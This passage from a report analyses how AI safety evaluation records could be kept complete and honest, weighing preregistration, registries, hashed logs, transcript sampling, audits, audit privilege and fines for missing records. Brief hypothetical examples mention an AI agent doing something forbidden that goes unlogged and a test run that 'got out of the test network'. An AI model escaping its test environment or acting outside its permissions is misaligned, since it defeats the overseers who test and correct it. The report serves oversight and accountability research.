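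A more serious problem is that a developer could register its plan after seeing the results of a secret test. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes. If a reviewer insisted on a different time limit, for example, the secret results would no longer match the plan. This safeguard works well when data are expensive to collect, but an AI developer could rerun the test with the new limit, already knowing roughly what score to expect.

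PREP-Eval lets developers keep their plans private or show them only to a trusted third party. This protects dangerous details, but outsiders can't count the plans that never led to a report. No dedicated repository for these plans exists yet. Carro and colleagues advise against using the procedure for very rushed tests, purely exploratory work or well-established routine tests, and a developer about to release a model could often claim one of those exceptions. They tried the procedure on five published studies and one hypothetical case, which shows that it can describe an evaluation but not that it makes reporting more honest.

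Preregistration has some official support. Carro and colleagues report that the British AI Security Institute uses it to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Two of PREP-Eval's authors work at the EU's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that testers also register the kinds of harm they are looking for, how they will sample, what result would change their decision, and how rare a failure the test should be able to detect. For example, a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has only a 39% chance of appearing in a test of 500 runs.

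*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls on journals and conferences to encourage or require preregistration, and on reviewers to ask how many configurations the researchers tried. These measures would put pressure on academics, but they wouldn't apply to model cards, which developers can publish without a journal.

A plan contains few admissions of fault, so people can write it fairly candidly. But they may make it vague, because a lawyer could use any departure from a precise plan against the company.

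### A ClinicalTrials.gov for AI

Some proposals would create public registries for AI like those for clinical trials. Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" where organisations would register a new product or major update and assess its psychological, ethical and societal effects before release. High-risk systems would have to meet safety thresholds before going on sale. That condition could protect the public, but it would also make a bad result very expensive for developers and give them more reason to choose an easy test.

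*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry without licences or mandatory standards. Developers would register each frontier model with their national government before public release. They would describe any evaluations they had run and the results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Developers would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to comply, but not for poor evaluation results.

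Businesses that use frontier models would also have to check that the models were registered. This could give the registry some of the leverage that medical journals had when they refused to publish unregistered trials.

McKernon and colleagues would register models rather than tests. A developer would complete its entry after most of the testing was over, so the entry couldn't reveal outcome switching or tests the developer chose not to mention. The registry would also keep sensitive information confidential, which would make it less useful to outside researchers.

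A registry of tests could publish each test's name, date and model version when the test starts, and keep the detailed plan sealed until the model's release. The developer would then have to add the result or explain why there wasn't one. The registry would still miss any test the developer never registered. In medicine, trial registries have reduced selective reporting but haven't ended it.

### What a published hash can prove

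A developer can prove that it hasn't changed a file without showing the file to anyone. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Suppose the developer publishes the hash of its log on March 1 and keeps the log secret. In October, a regulator demands the log, calculates its hash and compares it with the published one. If the two match, the log existed by March 1 and nobody has changed it since. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) calls this an "existence and integrity proof". The date has to come from a source other than the developer, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain.

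A hash chain protects a log that is still growing. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who edits entry 212 must also recalculate the hash in every later entry to hide the change. A computer can do that quickly, so the developer needs to deposit the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals.

But a hash can't show that the log was true or complete in the first place. The developer could have made 540 runs and recorded only 500. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, a company records everything its AI agent did. In the other, the agent also did something forbidden and the company left it out. The log, signatures and hashes are identical in both, so no check of them can show which happened. Zhao writes about agents in ordinary use, but the same argument applies to tests.

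A developer could also publish the hashes of five different sealed plans and later reveal only the plan that suits its results. To prevent this, a registry would have to demand the file behind every hash.

To find missing runs, an outsider needs a second record that the log's author doesn't control. *Hearsay* (2026) describes one for the software that operates an AI agent. A separate program stores every request the software sends to the model and every reply. Entries missing from the software's own log are omissions, and entries found only there are fabrications or rewrites. Zhao reports that a hash chain on the software's log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while comparison with the separate record revealed all 28.

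This is a small experiment with planted errors. Safety tests pose a harder problem because a developer that tests its own model usually controls the testing software, the model's servers and any second log. The second log would reveal careless mistakes by an engineer, but not deliberate concealment by the company. Records from an outside evaluator or a cloud computing provider would be better, and even a simple count of runs would help. If a run appears in the outside record but not in the developer's log, the log is incomplete. Proving that the log is complete is much harder, because it requires an outside record that no run could bypass.

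Many people support tamper-evident logs, and Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for AI agents requires them. The disagreement is over whether they are enough. They probably reduce candour only slightly, since nobody can read a file's contents from its hash, but an engineer may hesitate to record a half-formed worry that nobody can later delete.

### How many transcripts should a regulator read?

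A regulator that can't read every transcript can read a random sample. Suppose a developer has altered 10% of the transcripts in a large log. Each sampled transcript has a 0.9 chance of being genuine, so the chance that a sample of five includes at least one altered transcript is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. For a sample of 30, the chance is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a few important alterations. If the developer altered 1% of the transcripts, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them only 26% of the time. If it altered one transcript out of 500, the chance would be 6%.

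A sample is also weak evidence if the developer draws it, as companies do under the EU's rule requiring at least five random samples per relevant evaluation. If a company has altered 10% of its transcripts, 59% of five-transcript samples will contain only genuine ones. The company could keep drawing until it got a clean sample, which would take fewer than two attempts on average. A clean sample of 30 would take about 24 attempts, which a computer could make almost instantly.

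It would be safer for the developer to send the regulator a numbered list of all its runs, with a hash of each transcript, before the regulator chooses numbers at random. If the developer altered a transcript after learning that the regulator had picked it, the hash would no longer match.

Even that fails if the developer leaves whole runs off the list. If the developer in the cyberattack test deleted 40 of the 90 successful runs before making the list, the score would fall from 18% to 11% (50 out of 460). The regulator could read all 460 remaining transcripts without finding anything wrong, because each one would be genuine.

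The reader must also recognise an alteration, which may be difficult because a transcript can still read naturally after someone has removed a sentence. If readers notice only half of the altered transcripts they see, the chance of catching at least one drops from 41% to 23% with a sample of five, and from 96% to 79% with a sample of 30. Comparing the transcripts with a second copy would make alterations much easier to spot.

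The drafters of the EU's code chose samples of transcripts, which expose few company secrets. Researchers such as Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release whole logs by default, since nobody can rescore a test from 30 transcripts.

### Outside auditors

An auditor could inspect the logs at the company or keep a copy of them. Keeping a copy protects better against deletion, especially if the auditor receives each transcript as soon as the run ends. But it also gives thieves another store of dangerous material to target and plaintiffs another place to send a subpoena.

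*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including the model's internals, the training process, internal decisions, the use of computing power, and interviews with staff. The computing records would be particularly useful for finding missing runs. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's, so they could ask for the 34% figure even if the company preferred the 18% figure.

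Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the companies' own statements. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. An audit today therefore can't certify that a record is complete, though it can make omissions riskier for the company.

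Auditors also need independence from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work from its proposals.

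Some proposals rely partly on insurers and government buyers to encourage audits. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, wants New York to make assessments compulsory, as Illinois has done with audits. Schwab argues that developers shouldn't choose their own assessors, except perhaps for a transitional period of about 18 months, and that assessors should independently replicate developers' tests to check for cherry-picked results. Schwab cites Boeing, whose own employees did some of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people, and Enron, whose auditor was also its consultant.

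Companies can protect confidential information better in an audit than in a publication. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else. Engineers may speak more freely to an auditor than they would in a public document, but probably not if they expect the full report to be disclosed in a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", in which case the records would be more useful to auditors than to scientists.

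### Separate files for science, compliance and legal advice

A company could keep separate files for different readers. The science file would hold the transcripts, settings, scores and failed runs. The compliance file would compare the results with the law and the company's safety framework, and the legal file would hold the lawyers' advice. Researchers wouldn't have to search through legal arguments to find the data, and lawyers could give frank advice without putting it in a document that regulators regularly read.

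The records can serve both scientists and regulators only if all the files describe the same tests. If a company kept some tests for its lawyers, as Workday did with its bias tests, the science file would be incomplete.

A rule could require companies to include every evaluation run in the scientific record, whoever ordered it, and let lawyers withhold only what they write about the run. Companies would probably object that the choice of tests can reveal their lawyers' thinking, an argument the judge in the Workday case accepted.

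Engineers would also have to sort their own comments. "Run 212 got out of the test network" is an observation and belongs in the science file, while "ask legal whether we have to report this" belongs in the legal one. An engineer in a hurry might well write both in one message. If all the files used the same run numbers, an auditor could at least notice when a run appeared in the compliance file but not in the science file.

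Keeping separate records for scientists and regulators does little to make the scientific records more candid, because a court can still order the company to hand them over. For engineers to write more frankly, the law would have to protect some of what they write from disclosure. Schwab objects to confidentiality agreements that would keep an assessor's findings from regulators.

### Legal protection for companies that test themselves

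US states tried this kind of protection in the 1990s, when many companies were auditing their own compliance with pollution law and feared that the reports would become evidence. Colorado's regulators had taken action against the brewer Coors over air pollution that its own audit had revealed, though the regulators maintained that the audit wasn't truly voluntary. Colorado passed a law to protect audits in 1994, and many other states passed similar laws.

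The laws protected companies in two ways. Audit privilege kept a company's audit report out of court and often let the company withhold it from the regulator. Immunity spared the company a fine for violations that it found, reported and corrected.

Business groups and their allies supported the laws. The Independence Institute, in *Environmental Audits*, argued that many firms avoided audits because federal agencies insisted on the right to use the reports against them. ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model law for states, bars an opponent from obtaining a privileged report through discovery or forcing the auditors to testify about what the audit covers.

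The EPA opposed audit privilege and preferred its own policy of lower fines for companies that disclosed their own violations. Its *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* warns that some of the state laws can hinder prosecutions and keep the public from learning about environmental harm.

A survey of 988 factories by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that state environmental audit privilege or immunity laws led to more audits. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report that 78% of factories audited themselves in states with such a law, 82% in states with only an official audit policy, and 80% in states with neither. Among the factories that audited, 28%, 29% and 29% respectively had ever disclosed a violation. Most factories audited to find violations before an inspector did.

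Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which had also paid for the survey but didn't design the questions. Only 41% of the factories responded, and those that did no audits may have been less willing to answer. Whether a factory had ever disclosed a violation is also a crude measure, because one trivial disclosure counts the same as ten serious ones. In states with a protective law, 47% of the factories that didn't audit still named fear of their reports being used against them as a very important reason, so a new privilege may not reassure people who don't trust it.

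Later studies of pollution were more favourable to privilege. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, studied about 9,500 sites that produced or handled hazardous waste between 1992 and 2001. Privilege lowered a typical site's chance of violating the rules in a given year by an estimated 3 percentage points. State policies that reduced or waived penalties for companies that reported their own violations lowered it by 4 points, and immunity raised it by 1. Without any of these policies, the chance was 21%. Stafford could count only violations that inspectors had found, although the analysis adjusts for which sites they chose to visit.

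Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. Depending on the model, privilege reduced emissions by 8% to 16% and complete immunity increased them by 4.5% to 12%. Guerrero and Innes suggest that privilege encouraged companies to look for problems, while complete immunity left them too little incentive to prevent problems. Nearly every state with immunity also had privilege, and adding the two estimates implies that emissions in those states fell by about 4%.

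The survey and the pollution studies may be consistent, since companies with privilege could have done the same number of audits but made them more thorough. However, none of these studies examined the audit reports, so they provide no direct evidence that privilege made people write more candidly. States that passed the laws may also have changed in other ways that affected pollution.

The results give some support to a limited privilege for AI, but little to complete immunity. The law could protect engineers' written analysis of what went wrong while leaving the transcripts, settings and scores available to regulators and courts. The state environmental laws had similar limits. Privilege generally didn't cover information that also appeared in legally required reports, and companies usually lost it if they didn't promptly correct a violation.

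Protection could also depend on keeping a complete log. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, a full log cost the developer $11 million, including $6 million in expected damages, and a sanitised one cost $8 million. If a privilege covering only complete logs cut the expected damages to $1.5 million, the full log would cost $6.5 million, less than the sanitised one. Testing without a log would still cost only $5 million, so the law would also need a penalty for keeping no log.

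Victims would bear some of the burden. They could still obtain the transcripts, but not an engineer's note about run 212 that might have saved their lawyers months of reading. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection, a legal safe harbour for good-faith auditors and safety researchers who follow best practice. They want to avoid creating a gap in liability.

### Fines for missing records instead of bad results

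A law could also fine developers for omissions but not for bad results. A developer could then report the 34% score without being fined for it, but would be fined for deleting the successful runs. McKernon and colleagues' registry uses this kind of penalty when a developer fails to register a model.

The EPA tried something similar with polluters. In 1996, according to Stoner and Miller, it wrote to 22 steel mills, offering lower penalties to those that audited themselves and disclosed violations, and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve disclosed violations and paid no penalty. In Missouri, 45 rock-crushing companies came forward during a three-month amnesty and paid an average of about $20,000 each. The agency pursued companies that did not come forward, and the last of those cases ended with a penalty of about $400,000. Neither programme had a comparison group, but both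 gave companies a clear reason to disclose violations before an inspector arrived.

Fines like these work only if someone is likely to notice the omission. Suppose a bad result would cost a developer $20 million in sales, and there is a 10% chance that anyone would notice it was missing. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make hiding the result unprofitable. If an outside count of runs raised the chance to 80%, a fine of just over $25 million would be enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would rarely deter a developer in such a case.

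The law also needs to specify which records developers must keep because, as Schwab points out, developers held only to their own frameworks can promise very little. But too broad a list would encourage developers to hand over millions of transcripts that nobody has time to read.

Regulators can't ignore bad results altogether. If a test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they would want to stop its release. The delay could cost the developer far more than any fine, so the developer might be tempted to hide the result. Drug companies face the same temptation, but regulators still get fairly complete files from them by demanding plans in advance and raw data afterwards.

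### The designs compared

The most promising combination is a shared raw log with a published hash, an outside count of the runs, and an auditor who chooses which transcripts to read. Fines for missing records would give developers a reason to keep the log complete, and a limited legal privilege could protect what engineers write about the log. No AI developer has publicly tested this combination, so the table's judgements about candour are its least certain.

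| Design | Can others repeat the work? | Is the record complete? | Will people write candidly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Yes, if the plan gives exact settings | Only for tests that the developer registers | Mostly, but plans may be vague |
| Public registry | Only if entries are detailed and public | Reveals registered tests without results, but not unregistered tests | Less so if a model's release depends on the result |
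| Hashed log | No effect | No; a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed | Little effect |
| Random sampling | No; too few transcripts to rescore the test | Catches widespread alterations but not missing runs | Little effect |
| Outside audit | The auditor can, but others usually can't | More likely, especially if the auditor sees computing records | Depends on who can obtain the full report |
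| Separate files | Yes, if researchers can use the science file | Only if every run goes into the science file | Lawyers yes, engineers not much more than now |
| Limited privilege | Yes, if the raw log stays available | Only if protection depends on a complete log | Probably more so, but no direct evidence |
| Fines for missing records | Yes, if the law requires settings and transcripts | More likely, if someone can detect the gaps | More so than with fines for bad results |
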